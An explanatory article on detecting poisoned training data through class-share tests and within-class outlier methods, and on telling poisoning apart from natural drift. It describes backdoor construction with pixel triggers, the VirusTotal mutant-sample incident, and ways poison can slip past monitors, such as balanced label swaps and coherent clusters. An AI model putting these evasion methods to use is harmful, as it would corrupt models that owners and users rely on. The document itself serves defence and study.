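# Detecting poisoned training data from class distributions and concentrated outliers, and telling it apart from natural drift

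## Poisoned data, natural drift and the two warning signs

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. The risk is greatest for models that are repeatedly retrained on data from many outside participants, such as user accounts, devices, hospitals, paid annotators or websites. An attacker who controls a few of these participants controls a small part of the training data. Two signs may reveal such an attack. The contents or frequency of a class (one of the categories the model assigns) may change, and the unusual examples may come mostly from a handful of participants. Neither sign proves poisoning, because data that nobody has tampered with also changes as real-world conditions change.

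Both signs appeared in an incident at VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for antivirus tools to classify. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, outlines the incident. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of the samples had arrived through the platform within a short time. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was 74 to 98 percent similar, and they all had the same compile time, the moment at which source code is turned into a runnable program. Someone had taken a real sample and used metame, a publicly available tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as members of the family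 anyway. The variants therefore entered the data used to train detection models to recognise that family.

The surge alone could have been an outbreak. A real outbreak can also produce many files with one compile time, if criminals send the same program to many victims. It is much harder to explain why the code would vary by up to a quarter while the compile time stays fixed, or why anyone would spread ransomware that does not run. The evidence for a common origin therefore came from the files, and MITRE does not report which accounts uploaded them. MITRE also lists the actor as unknown, cites no published investigation and gives no figure for the damage to any vendor's detector. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says the purpose was to make detectors misclassify the family, but it relies on MITRE's entry, so the motive remains an inference.

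### Training on other people's data

In supervised training, each example pairs an input x, such as an image or a file, with a label y that names its class. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then classify unlabeled inputs. The procedure does not check whether the labels are correct, so a model trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers.

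Most owners have to retrain their models because the data a model receives in use slowly drifts away from the data it was trained on. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes a common routine. A program keeps a window of recent examples and tracks a measure of performance, such as the error rate. When the measure crosses a threshold, the program retrains the model on the window. Other systems update continuously, without a threshold.

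Either way, recent contributors can influence the next version of the model. NIST gives the example of industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on sensor readings from normal operation to keep up with slow changes in the plant. An attacker can imitate the readings of corrupted sensors while operators collect this data, and the detector learns to accept them. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations, had the same weakness, and the company took it down in less than a day in 2016. Gmail's spam filter had it too, and attackers tried to retrain the filter with millions of emails. As at VirusTotal, the attackers acted after a first model was released and relied on later updates.

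### Three ways to poison a class

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker gives examples of one class the label of another. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured its effect on three simple classifiers. They took 8,000 training images from each of two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They then gave random wrong labels to a randomly chosen 5, 10 or 20 percent of the images. On the digits, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90 to 83 percent with 20 percent of the labels wrong. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

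A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Khan and Abusaqer created backdoors by adding a white three-by-three-pixel square to the corner of some training images and relabeling those images as class 0. The trained models then assigned 97 to 100 percent of the test images with the square to class 0, although none of those images belonged to that class. Accuracy on clean digits never changed by much more than one percentage point. The random forest trained on 5 percent poisoned data assigned every digit with the square to class 0, while its accuracy on clean digits was 94.8 percent, compared with 94.75 percent before the attack.

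An operator who watched only accuracy would therefore have noticed the flipped labels in the linear models but missed the backdoor. Counting labels would have revealed the backdoor but not the random flips, which move examples between all classes at about the same rate. In a balanced dataset, such flips hardly change the class shares (the fraction of the data that carries each label). The backdoor put all of its examples into class 0. Khan and Abusaqer did not test any defence, but their design implies that 5 percent poison raised that class's share from about 10 to about 15 percent.

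Unlike both of these attacks, clean-label poisoning requires no control over labels. Its examples have labels that look correct to a human, and the harm comes from the inputs. *SAGE* (2026) rates it as stealthier than label flipping because each poisoned example remains consistent with its label. One such attack, feature collision, exploits the feature vector, the list of numbers a model uses internally to represent an input. The attacker makes small changes to a correctly labelled image until its feature vector is close to that of a target image from another class. After training on the altered image, the model tends to give the target the altered image's label.

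NIST points out that malware classification is well suited to clean-label attacks because anyone can submit a file to a sharing platform, while antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. In the VirusTotal incident, the vendors labeled files that the attacker had made. However, a backdoor without false labels typically needs more poisoned examples to work than one with them, which gives a monitor more examples it could find.

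### Natural drift

Natural drift is change over time in the data that nobody caused in order to harm the model. To define it, write p(x, y) for the probability that the next example has input x and label y. The data has drifted if this joint distribution is different at two points in time. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x)

Here p(y) is the frequency of a class, and p(x | y) describes what members of that class look like. In the other factorization, p(x) is the frequency of an input, and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given that input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses these factors to distinguish three kinds of drift.

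In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays in August, when 0.1 percent of patients have the disease. In January, the model flags 5 percent of patients. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

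In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a camera that has recorded cars only in sunshine. Its pictures look quite different in snow, but the definition of a car does not depend on the weather.

Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), so that the correct label for a given input changes. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a model that predicts illnesses from symptoms. When a new strain emerges, symptoms that used to indicate one illness may now indicate another.

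Researchers use drift terms differently. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) use "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), as many researchers do. They call a change in p(y | x) "real drift" and a change in p(x) "virtual drift".

These kinds of shift can also overlap. Suppose that 90 percent of pneumonia patients cough and 10 percent of everyone else does. These figures are invented to illustrate a point that Lipton and colleagues make about epidemics. When 0.1 percent of people have pneumonia, the chance that a coughing person has it is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.9 percent. When 5 percent have it, the chance is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32 percent. The disease has not changed, but p(y | x) for a cough has risen more than thirtyfold. Whether an analyst calls this label shift or concept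 drift depends on which part of the distribution they take to be fixed. Lipton and colleagues say that without some assumption about how p(x, y) changes, nobody can detect and correct a shift from unlabelled new data.

Poisoning alters the same distribution. Adding many examples with one label raises p(y) for that class in the training data, much as label shift does. Flipping labels alters p(y | x) in the training data, much as concept drift does, although the correct labels in the world have not changed. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 drift detectors by putting four kinds of artificial drift into real data. One of the four was a swap of class labels, which an attacker could also make.

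Drift can also be classified by its timing. In sudden drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment, as happened to shopping habits at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist for a while and a growing share of examples comes from the new one, as when customers' preferences move from one product to another. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) gives a formula for gradual drift. If the change begins at example t₁ and ends at example t₂, the probability that example j comes from the new distribution is (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁), which rises from 0 to 1.

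In incremental drift, a single distribution changes in small steps with no clear before and after, as growing conditions do when the climate warms. In recurring drift, an old distribution returns. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport use, which alternates between weekday and weekend patterns. A monitor that compared each Saturday with the Friday before it would raise an alarm every week.

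Attackers can imitate these changes. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish scattered corrupted examples from poison that forms a coherent group. Filters for outliers (examples far from the rest of their group) may catch the scattered kind if there is not too much of it. They tend to miss a coherent group because its members resemble one another. Such a group can also make a drift detector report a change that never happened, and the owner then retrains the model on the attacker's data. The mutants at VirusTotal were closer to the coherent kind, which is a reason to watch whole classes as well as single examples.

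Refusing all unfamiliar data would not solve the problem, because the model could not adapt to real changes in the data distribution and would go out of date.

### A small example, and what a monitor can see

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a classifier with ten classes, A to J. In each round, 200 participants send 50 labelled examples each, for a batch of 10,000 that is normally split equally among the classes. In one round, two participants send 50 examples each, all wrongly labelled B. The other 198 send their usual data.

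A monitor is the person or program that inspects the batch before the company retrains the model. It has each example's label, features, source and arrival time. The labels give each class's share of the batch, which a statistical test can compare with the shares in earlier rounds. The monitor can use the features to look for examples that are unusual for their class, and the sources to check whether those examples come from a few participants. Arrival times show when a change began and how fast it grew.

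The monitor usually lacks the true label. The B on each of those hundred examples is only a participant's claim. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that in some fields the verified label arrives so late that tracking a model's errors becomes impractical, so monitors there have to rely on features or on the model's own predictions. The company could pay experts to relabel a selection, but that takes money and time. Korycki and Krawczyk observe that poison can use up this budget too, because a labelling program is most likely to send experts the examples that seem to come from a new distribution. The company spends the money even if the expert recognises every one of them as an attack.

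Intent does not appear in the data. Two annotators who misread their instructions and marked every C as a B could submit the same hundred examples as two saboteurs.

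## Comparing how often each class appears

Counting labels takes less computation than any other way of looking for the hundred suspicious examples in the ten-class batch. The first step is to choose a reference window, the period of earlier data used to estimate each class's expected share. A long window gives more precise estimates, while a short, recent one follows natural drift more closely. But a window that moves forward every round also includes any poisoned examples that earlier checks missed.

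Suppose that, based on long experience, we expect each class to make up 10 percent of labels, or 1,000 in a batch of 10,000. If the 9,900 examples from the 198 honest participants split equally among the classes, each class receives 990. The other two participants label all 100 of their examples B, so B has 1,090 labels and every other class has 990.

### Testing all classes together and one at a time

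Pearson's chi-square statistic combines the deviations of all the classes. If Oⱼ is the observed count of class j and Eⱼ is its expected count, then

χ² = Σⱼ (Oⱼ − Eⱼ)² / Eⱼ

B contributes 90² / 1,000 = 8.1, and the other nine classes contribute 10² / 1,000 = 0.1 each, so χ² is 9.0. When nothing has changed, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of classes because the counts must add up to 10,000. Chance alone produces a value of 9.0 or more in about 44 percent of batches (p ≈ 0.44). An alarm at the usual 5 percent level requires a value of 16.9, so this batch does not trigger one.

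The monitor can also test B alone. NIST's *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?* gives the formula for comparing an observed proportion p̂ with an expected proportion p₀ in a sample of N:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / N)

For B, z is (0.109 − 0.1) / 0.003 = 3.0, and chance produces a deviation that large in either direction only about 0.3 percent of the time. In NIST's example, 26 of 200 wafers (13 percent) have a defect, against an expected 10 percent. That excess of three percentage points is over three times B's, but z is only 1.41 because the sample is so small.

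Nothing singled out class B in advance, so the monitor has to test all ten classes. Ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would raise at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of clean batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of tests K, so the monitor raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α / K, which is 0.005 here. Equivalently, it can multiply B's p-value by ten and compare the result with α. The result is about 0.03, so B still triggers an alarm. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, chose this correction because it is conservative and does not require strong assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. This matters for class shares, which are dependent because one can rise only if others fall.

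The two tests give different results for the same deviation, even though z² and chi-square both equal 9.0, because they allow for different amounts of random variation. In a clean batch, z² averages 1 because the single-class test has one degree of freedom, while chi-square averages 9 because the joint test has nine. The joint test works better when poison raises several classes by amounts too small to stand out individually.

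This example understates how well the chi-square test works because it assumes that clean data split exactly equally among the classes. In real data, random variation in the clean labels would add about 9 to the statistic on average, bringing it to about 18, just above the threshold. Over many batches like this one, the chi-square test would catch the attack about half the time, and the corrected test on B would catch it a little under 60 percent of the time.

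The calculation also treats the expected shares as exact. If the reference window were a single earlier batch of 10,000 with 1,000 Bs, its own sampling error would reduce z to about 2.1 and raise the corrected p-value to about 0.37. With ten earlier batches, the corrected p-value would be about 0.04.

A more serious problem is that both tests assume every label is an independent draw. Labels from the same participant are often related, as when a specialist clinic sends mostly one diagnosis. In the extreme case, each of the 200 participants sends only one class, and the batch holds 200 independent draws instead of 10,000. The standard deviation of B's share is then 2.1 percentage points instead of 0.3, so an excess of 0.9 points is within ordinary variation. An operator with such participants should set thresholds from the variation between past batches.

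The formulas also become unreliable for very rare classes. NIST's rule of thumb requires at least five examples in every group of a chi-square test. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative that works for any statistic. A program draws many artificial batches of the right size from the reference shares, computes the statistic for each, and uses the value that only 5 percent of them exceed as the cutoff.

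Rare classes are not necessarily harder to protect, though. If B normally made up 1 percent of the labels, the same two participants would raise its count from 100 to 199, and z would be about 10.

### Measuring the size of a change

Banks often use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones on whom they built a credit model. If qⱼ is the share of class j in the reference window and Pⱼ is its share in the new batch, then

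PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

By a rule of thumb from 1994, a PSI below 0.1 shows no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more shows a large one. The PSI in the example is about 0.0009. It would not reach 0.1 until 26 of the 200 participants sent only Bs, which would more than double B's share, to 21.7 percent.

The rule does not account for sample size. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated its behaviour with ten equally common categories. With 50 observations and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24 percent of runs. With 500 observations from a population whose true PSI was 0.1, PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03 percent of runs. They also note that the sample size n times PSI follows the same distribution as the chi-square statistic when nothing has changed and the sample is large. In the example, n × PSI is 8.7, close to the 9.0 from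 the chi-square formula. A PSI threshold at the 5 percent significance level would therefore be about 0.0017 in that example, roughly one-sixtieth of 0.1.

The bankers object to such a low threshold because large samples make trivial changes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100,000 customers whose proportion of men moves from 50 to 50.5 percent. A test finds this change significant, with a p-value of 0.0015, although it would hardly matter to a credit model. Potgieter and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a tolerance in advance and testing whether any category has moved by more than that.

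This makes sense for credit scoring, but a small change in class shares can accompany a very harmful attack. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, at 5 percent poison, gives a PSI of only 0.019 if the classes were initially balanced. Chi-square on their 8,000 images would be about 180, far more than chance could explain. A tolerance also lets an attacker shift the class shares up to that limit without being flagged. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the excess of Bs in the example would be accepted.

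### Numeric features and repeated tests

Some inputs are numbers, such as a file's size or a pixel's brightness. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples of a numeric feature by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Here F_p(z) is the fraction of reference values that are at most z, and F_q(z) is the same fraction for the new data. The test is unsuitable for class labels because it requires ordered values. Classes A to J have no natural order, and rearranging them would change D.

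Testing many features again requires the Bonferroni correction. Rabanser and colleagues applied the test to the official training and test images of MNIST, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. For images of the digit 6, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Nobody had attacked MNIST, and the difference did not harm the classifier.

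Correcting for the number of classes or features tested does not account for repeated testing over time. A monitor that tests a batch every week at an overall significance level of 5 percent will raise two or three false alarms a year on average. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated a stream that never changed and tested its average 81 times as observations accumulated. The chance of at least one false alarm was 23 percent. It would have been 98 percent if each test had used an independent sample.

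A change-point model splits the data received so far at every possible point, compares the parts before and after each split, and takes the largest difference. The alarm threshold rises as the stream grows, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at each step at a chosen level.

### When true labels are missing

If labels arrive late, the monitor can run a fixed model on the new inputs and compare the predicted classes with earlier predictions. The predicted shares are not the true shares, because the model makes mistakes. Lipton and colleagues correct for this with Black Box Shift Estimation, which treats the model as a black box. Let p describe the old data, q the new data, y the true class and ŷ the predicted one. Then

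q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j)

The monitor can count the left side directly. The terms p(ŷ = i | y = j) form the confusion matrix, which gives how often the model predicts class i for examples of class j. The company measures this matrix on old labelled data held out from training. With ten classes, there are ten equations and ten unknown shares q(y = j), and inverting the matrix solves for the shares.

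In the pneumonia example, suppose the model flags 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 0.02 percent of everyone else, which fits the 0.1 percent of patients it flagged in August. When it flags 5 percent in January, the equation becomes 0.05 = 0.8q + 0.0002(1 − q), so the true rate q is about 6.2 percent.

The main assumption is label shift, under which the model makes the same mistakes at the same rates as before. Every class in the new data must also have appeared in the old data, and the matrix must be invertible, which it isn't if the model cannot tell two classes apart.

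More recent methods keep the label-shift assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports more accurate estimates than expectation-maximization, the main alternative to the confusion matrix, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) extends estimation to streaming data. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives analysts a test they can repeat without fixing a sample size in advance. The test only checks a proposed correction, and the paper still recommends Black Box Shift Estimation for measuring the size of a shift.

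Rabanser and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test how well a model's outputs reveal a change in the data. When they removed some or all of the images of one class, tests on the model's predicted probabilities detected the change in 40 percent of runs with 1,000 new images and 70 percent with 10,000. They do not offer the method as a defence against a determined attacker, who could alter the inputs without changing the predictions because many different inputs produce the same output.

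Poisoning usually breaks the label-shift assumption, since a C labelled B does not look like a real B. This suggests comparing the claimed labels with those predicted by a model trained before the attack. If real Bs have become more common, both counts of B should rise. If the hundred extra Bs are mislabelled, the model will assign most of them to their true classes, and only the claimed count will rise. Lipton and colleagues did not test this on poisoned data, and concept drift could produce the same difference between the counts.

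### Changes that the totals hide

A stable total can hide a large change in a small group. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the masking effect in *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*, and they monitor each cluster of similar examples separately. Practitioners described a similar approach in four of the seven sessions in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), tracking separate figures for groups such as countries or product categories.

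Dividing the data means more tests and therefore a higher corrected threshold, but it can raise z by much more. Suppose that the 200 participants come equally from 20 countries, and both attackers are in the same one. Its participants send 500 examples, including 140 Bs instead of the expected 50, so z is 13.4. The corrected threshold for 200 combinations of class and country is about 3.7. The data can be divided further by testing each participant separately.

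*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of masking in online comment moderation. Its system tracks the distribution of text, the model's uncertainty, the share of comments predicted to be toxic, the rate of attacks on people's identity, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. The paper compares earlier comments from the Civil Comments dataset with 6,500 from 2017. The distance between the text distributions was 0.0775, well below the alarm threshold of 0.30, and the predicted toxic share fell by only 0.11 percentage points. But identity attacks rose by 3.25 points and missed toxic comments by 1.23 points. A monitor that counted only predicted classes would not have detected that the model was getting worse.

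The lack of an alarm from the overall text monitor is weaker evidence, because its threshold was very high. It raised no alarm even when Xin and colleagues switched to a different dataset of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The more sensitive monitors also need identity annotations and true labels, which a live system may lack.

DriftGuard responds to an alarm by retraining on 800 selected examples, which raised the proportion of toxic comments it caught in the 2017 data from 84.5 to 87.8 percent. It fills 35 percent of the selection by favouring comments that are labelled toxic but that the model rates as harmless. Xin and colleagues studied drift, not poisoning, but a harmless comment with its label flipped to toxic also fits that description. If an attacker supplied the labels, the rule could therefore favour poisoned examples.

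### Attacks that leave the shares unchanged

Label flips don't change the class totals if equal numbers go in each direction. In the example, each participant normally sends five examples of every class. The two attackers could label all ten of their Bs as C and all ten of their Cs as B, and both classes would still have 1,000 labels. They could even label every A as B, every B as C and so on, with every J as A. No test on the class totals would detect this, although all hundred of their labels would be wrong. Comparing each example's claimed label with its predicted label might still expose these attacks.

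Clean-label poisoning also leaves each class's share of the data unchanged if the attacker keeps the usual mix of classes. Someone who alters the inputs of existing examples and keeps their correct labels causes no surge, unlike the attacker at VirusTotal. Comparing claimed with predicted labels may still help against feature collision, because an older model may predict the target's class for the poisoned example.

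More generally, an attacker can replace honest examples with poisoned ones that have the same label, but this limits how much poison they can add. Two participants who keep to their normal mix can supply only ten poisoned Bs per round, and getting a hundred into one batch would take twenty participants. The ten wouldn't change the label counts, so a monitor could find them only by comparing their features with those of the other 990 Bs.

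## Finding outliers and hidden subgroups inside a class

A picture of a C mislabeled as B looks ordinary in a batch that contains a thousand Cs, but it is an outlier among the examples labeled B. A monitor that compares each example with the whole batch won't flag it. The monitor has to compare each example with others that have the same label, which means estimating p(x | y) instead of p(x). Some checks look for single examples far from the rest of their class. Others look for a second group hidden inside the class, which is how a coherent set of poisoned examples would appear.

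### Distances to the centre and to neighbours

The simplest check measures how far an example is from the centre of its class. If μ_y is the average of all the inputs labelled y, each written as a list of numbers, the distance is

d(x) = ‖x − μ_y‖

and the monitor flags the examples with the largest values. Poisoned examples can distort this measure because they count towards the average too. If the hundred false Bs in the ten-class batch all lie in one place, they pull the centre of the 1,090 Bs about 9 percent of the way towards themselves. The centre can also describe an honest class badly. If B contains two natural varieties, its centre falls in the gap between them, and a poisoned example in that gap would look more typical than any real B.

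In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided both problems by using a trusted set, a small collection of examples verified as clean, and by relying mostly on distances to neighbours. Their filter splits the trusted set by class and gives each trusted example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Each class's threshold is the 99th percentile of its scores. The filter then scores each new example against the trusted examples of its claimed class and discards it if the score exceeds the threshold. If the honest data has not drifted, about 1 percent of honest examples should also exceed the threshold.

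The team attacked linear classifiers with examples optimised to do as much damage as possible. On a set of emails, poison equal to 20 percent of the training data raised the spam filter's error rate from 11.2 to 19.5 percent, and the fifth-neighbour filter brought it back to 11.4 percent. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error rate from 3.7 to 39.1 percent. Filtering reduced it to about 7 percent, still nearly twice the clean rate. A score that compares the density of examples around a point with the density around its neighbours did best on the emails but worst on the digits, probably because density is hard to estimate across 784 pixels.

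Ordinary label flips were harder to catch. When the attacker flipped randomly chosen labels in the email data, the error was 18.0 percent without the filter and 14.9 percent with it. The optimised examples did more harm but lay far from the clean data, because the attack algorithm had no penalty for making them conspicuous. Paudice and colleagues conclude that attackers face a trade-off between damage and detectability. Their experiments also gave the defender a trusted set as large as the training set (200 emails or 800 digits), and a company with that much verified data could train on it instead.

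A neighbour check can compare labels as well as distances. *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, by Li, Miller and colleagues, describes a defence that gives each example the most common label among its K nearest neighbours. If the hundred false Bs are varied pictures of Cs, they lie among 990 correctly labelled Cs. Only about one in eleven of their neighbours is also false, so the check restores the correct label. But if they are near-copies of one picture, like the mutants at VirusTotal, the ten nearest neighbours of each are other copies, all labelled B, and the check keeps the false label. Li and colleagues point out this weakness, and add that the defender needs clean data to choose K, which strongly affects the results.

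The same idea can help against clean-label poison if the monitor measures distances between feature vectors instead of raw inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes such a defence against feature collision. If an attacker moves an image's features close to those of a target from another class, the image's neighbours tend to come from that class, so its label, though correct, differs from theirs.

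### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also used feature vectors in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, which proposed activation clustering to find backdoors without a trusted set. They reasoned that a model with a backdoor gives honest and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. For example, it recognises a real speed-limit sign by its features, but puts a stop sign with a sticker in the same class because it detects both the stop sign and the sticker. The feature vectors should therefore differ even though the output is the same.

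The defender trains a neural network on all the data, including the poisoned examples, then runs every training example through the network and records the output of the last hidden layer. The defender groups these feature vectors by class, compresses each vector to ten numbers, and uses k-means to split each class into two clusters. K-means assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, recalculates the centres, and repeats until they settle.

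In one experiment, Chen and colleagues put a small pattern on some MNIST digits and labelled each as the next digit up, so that 10 percent of every class was poisoned. The clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97 percent accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead was only 58.6 percent accurate, which shows how much the method depends on what the network has learned. The separation was perfect on traffic signs and film reviews.

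K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender needs another test to decide whether either is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three. The most reliable, exclusionary reclassification, requires an extra training run. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model on the remaining data, and uses that model to classify the removed examples. If the model gives l of them their own label and p of them the most common other label, the ratio l / p should be high for clean data and low for poison. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so the default threshold of 1 separated them.

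Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes much less computation. When 15 percent of a class was poison, one cluster usually held 15 percent of the examples, whereas clean classes tended to split more evenly. But two of the ten clean classes split 30 to 70, so a small cluster does not prove an attack. The test also assumes a limit on how much of a class the attacker can supply.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a is an example's average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the other cluster, its score is

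s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the class is the average over its examples. A value near 1 means that the clusters are far apart. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and most poisoned ones scored at least 0.15, so Chen and colleagues suggested a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The class of warning signs scored 0.09 with or without poison. It contains many kinds of sign, and the poison came from two other classes. Exclusionary reclassification still identified the poisoned cluster, 99 percent of which the new model assigned to the classes it had come from.

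The clustering itself still worked on a varied class. When the team merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits, the clusters separated poison from clean images almost perfectly. The team's explanation is that the network had to tell these three digits from the ones that supplied the poison but not from each other, so its features did not emphasise the differences among them.

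Fixing the number of clusters at two is not the only option. Li and colleagues let the data decide, using a mixture model that represents each class as a combination of several probability distributions, called components. They choose the number of components that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = ½ |θ| ln n − L

where |θ| is the number of parameters in the model, n is the number of examples, and L is the log-likelihood, which rises as the model fits the data better. An extra component must improve the fit enough to justify its parameters. The program then tests each component by moving examples that fit another class better to that class, and by revising or deleting what remains. If this lowers the BIC, it treats the moved examples as poison. The method needs no trusted set, but Li and colleagues designed it for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, not for backdoors,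 and note that it may remove honest outliers too.

### Spectral signatures

A second group inside a class also stretches the class in one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this effect to rank examples by suspicion. As in activation clustering, the defender trains a network on the untrusted data and takes the feature vector R(xᵢ) of every example. For a class with n examples, the program computes the average vector

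R̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ R(xᵢ)

and subtracts it from each feature vector, which centres the class at zero. The centred vectors form the rows of a matrix. Its top right singular vector, v, is the direction of length 1 along which the class varies most. The outlier score of example i is its squared projection onto that direction:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again from scratch.

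To see why poison should score highly, let ε be the poisoned fraction of the class and Δ the difference between the average feature vectors of the honest and poisoned examples. If Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the honest and poisoned groups, which describe how each group varies in every direction, the covariance of the whole class is

Σ_F = (1 − ε) Σ_D + ε Σ_W + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the line between the two groups. If this added variance is large compared with the natural variation, v points roughly along that line. The class average is much closer to the honest majority, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖, than to the poison, at (1 − ε)‖Δ‖. With 100 false Bs among 1,090, and ignoring natural variation, each false B would score about a hundred times as high as an honest one.

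Tran and colleagues proved that the ranking separates the groups, apart from a small fraction of each, whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. For the hundred false Bs, this requires a gap of about 8σ. For ten poisoned Bs in a class of 1,000, the number two attackers could supply without changing the label counts, it requires about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and its constant is somewhat arbitrary. Still, it shows why a small number of poisoned examples must be more unusual before this method is certain to find them.

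The experiments used CIFAR-10, whose training set has 5,000 images in each class. In the main results, after the researchers added 250 poisoned images to one class, the trained models gave the attacker's label to between 74 and nearly 100 percent of test images with the trigger. The filter usually removed all or almost all of the poison. In its worst run it left 57 poisoned images, but retraining still reduced the attack's success rate to 2.0 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a model trained without poison. The method also worked when the team merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and poisoned it with cars. Like clustering, it failed when applied to raw pixels.

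The algorithm achieved these results by removing 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every class, because it does not know which class the attacker chose. With 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, but rare, valid examples are probably among the first removed. The ranking alone also can't show whether a class has been poisoned, because every class has 375 highest-scoring images either way.

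### Estimating how clean data varies

The signature can disappear if clean examples vary more in some other direction than in the one that separates them from the poison. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a robust estimate of the covariance, which a minority of unusual examples cannot change much. Rescaling the feature vectors by that estimate makes natural variation roughly equal in all directions, so the extra variance from poison is easier to see. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes two additions: a procedure for choosing the number of singular vectors and the likely target class, and a score based on quantum entropy that can use several directions at once instead of only the top one.

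SPECTRE improved on the original method against several attacks, but its results vary with the data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it against an attack on distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. The defender even knew which class the attacker had targeted. SPECTRE separated poison from clean data on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent on STL10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles.

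SCAn, which *Demon in the Variant* (2019) introduced and which appeared in its final form in 2021, asks whether one group or two explains a class better. It assumes that the feature vectors of a clean class follow a single Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional bell curve. A poisoned class should follow two, with different centres but the same covariance. An algorithm splits each class into the two groups that fit best, and a likelihood ratio compares the results. If L₁ is the likelihood of the data with one group and L₂ the likelihood with two, the usual statistic is

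J = 2 ln(L₂ / L₁)

and a value that is unusually large compared with those of other classes raises an alarm. Information about variation comes from all the classes, so one poisoned class has less influence on it. The method needs some clean data, although a set 1 percent the size of the training data was enough against attacks with up to eight triggers. The tests covered only images.

### Combining two checks on chest X-rays

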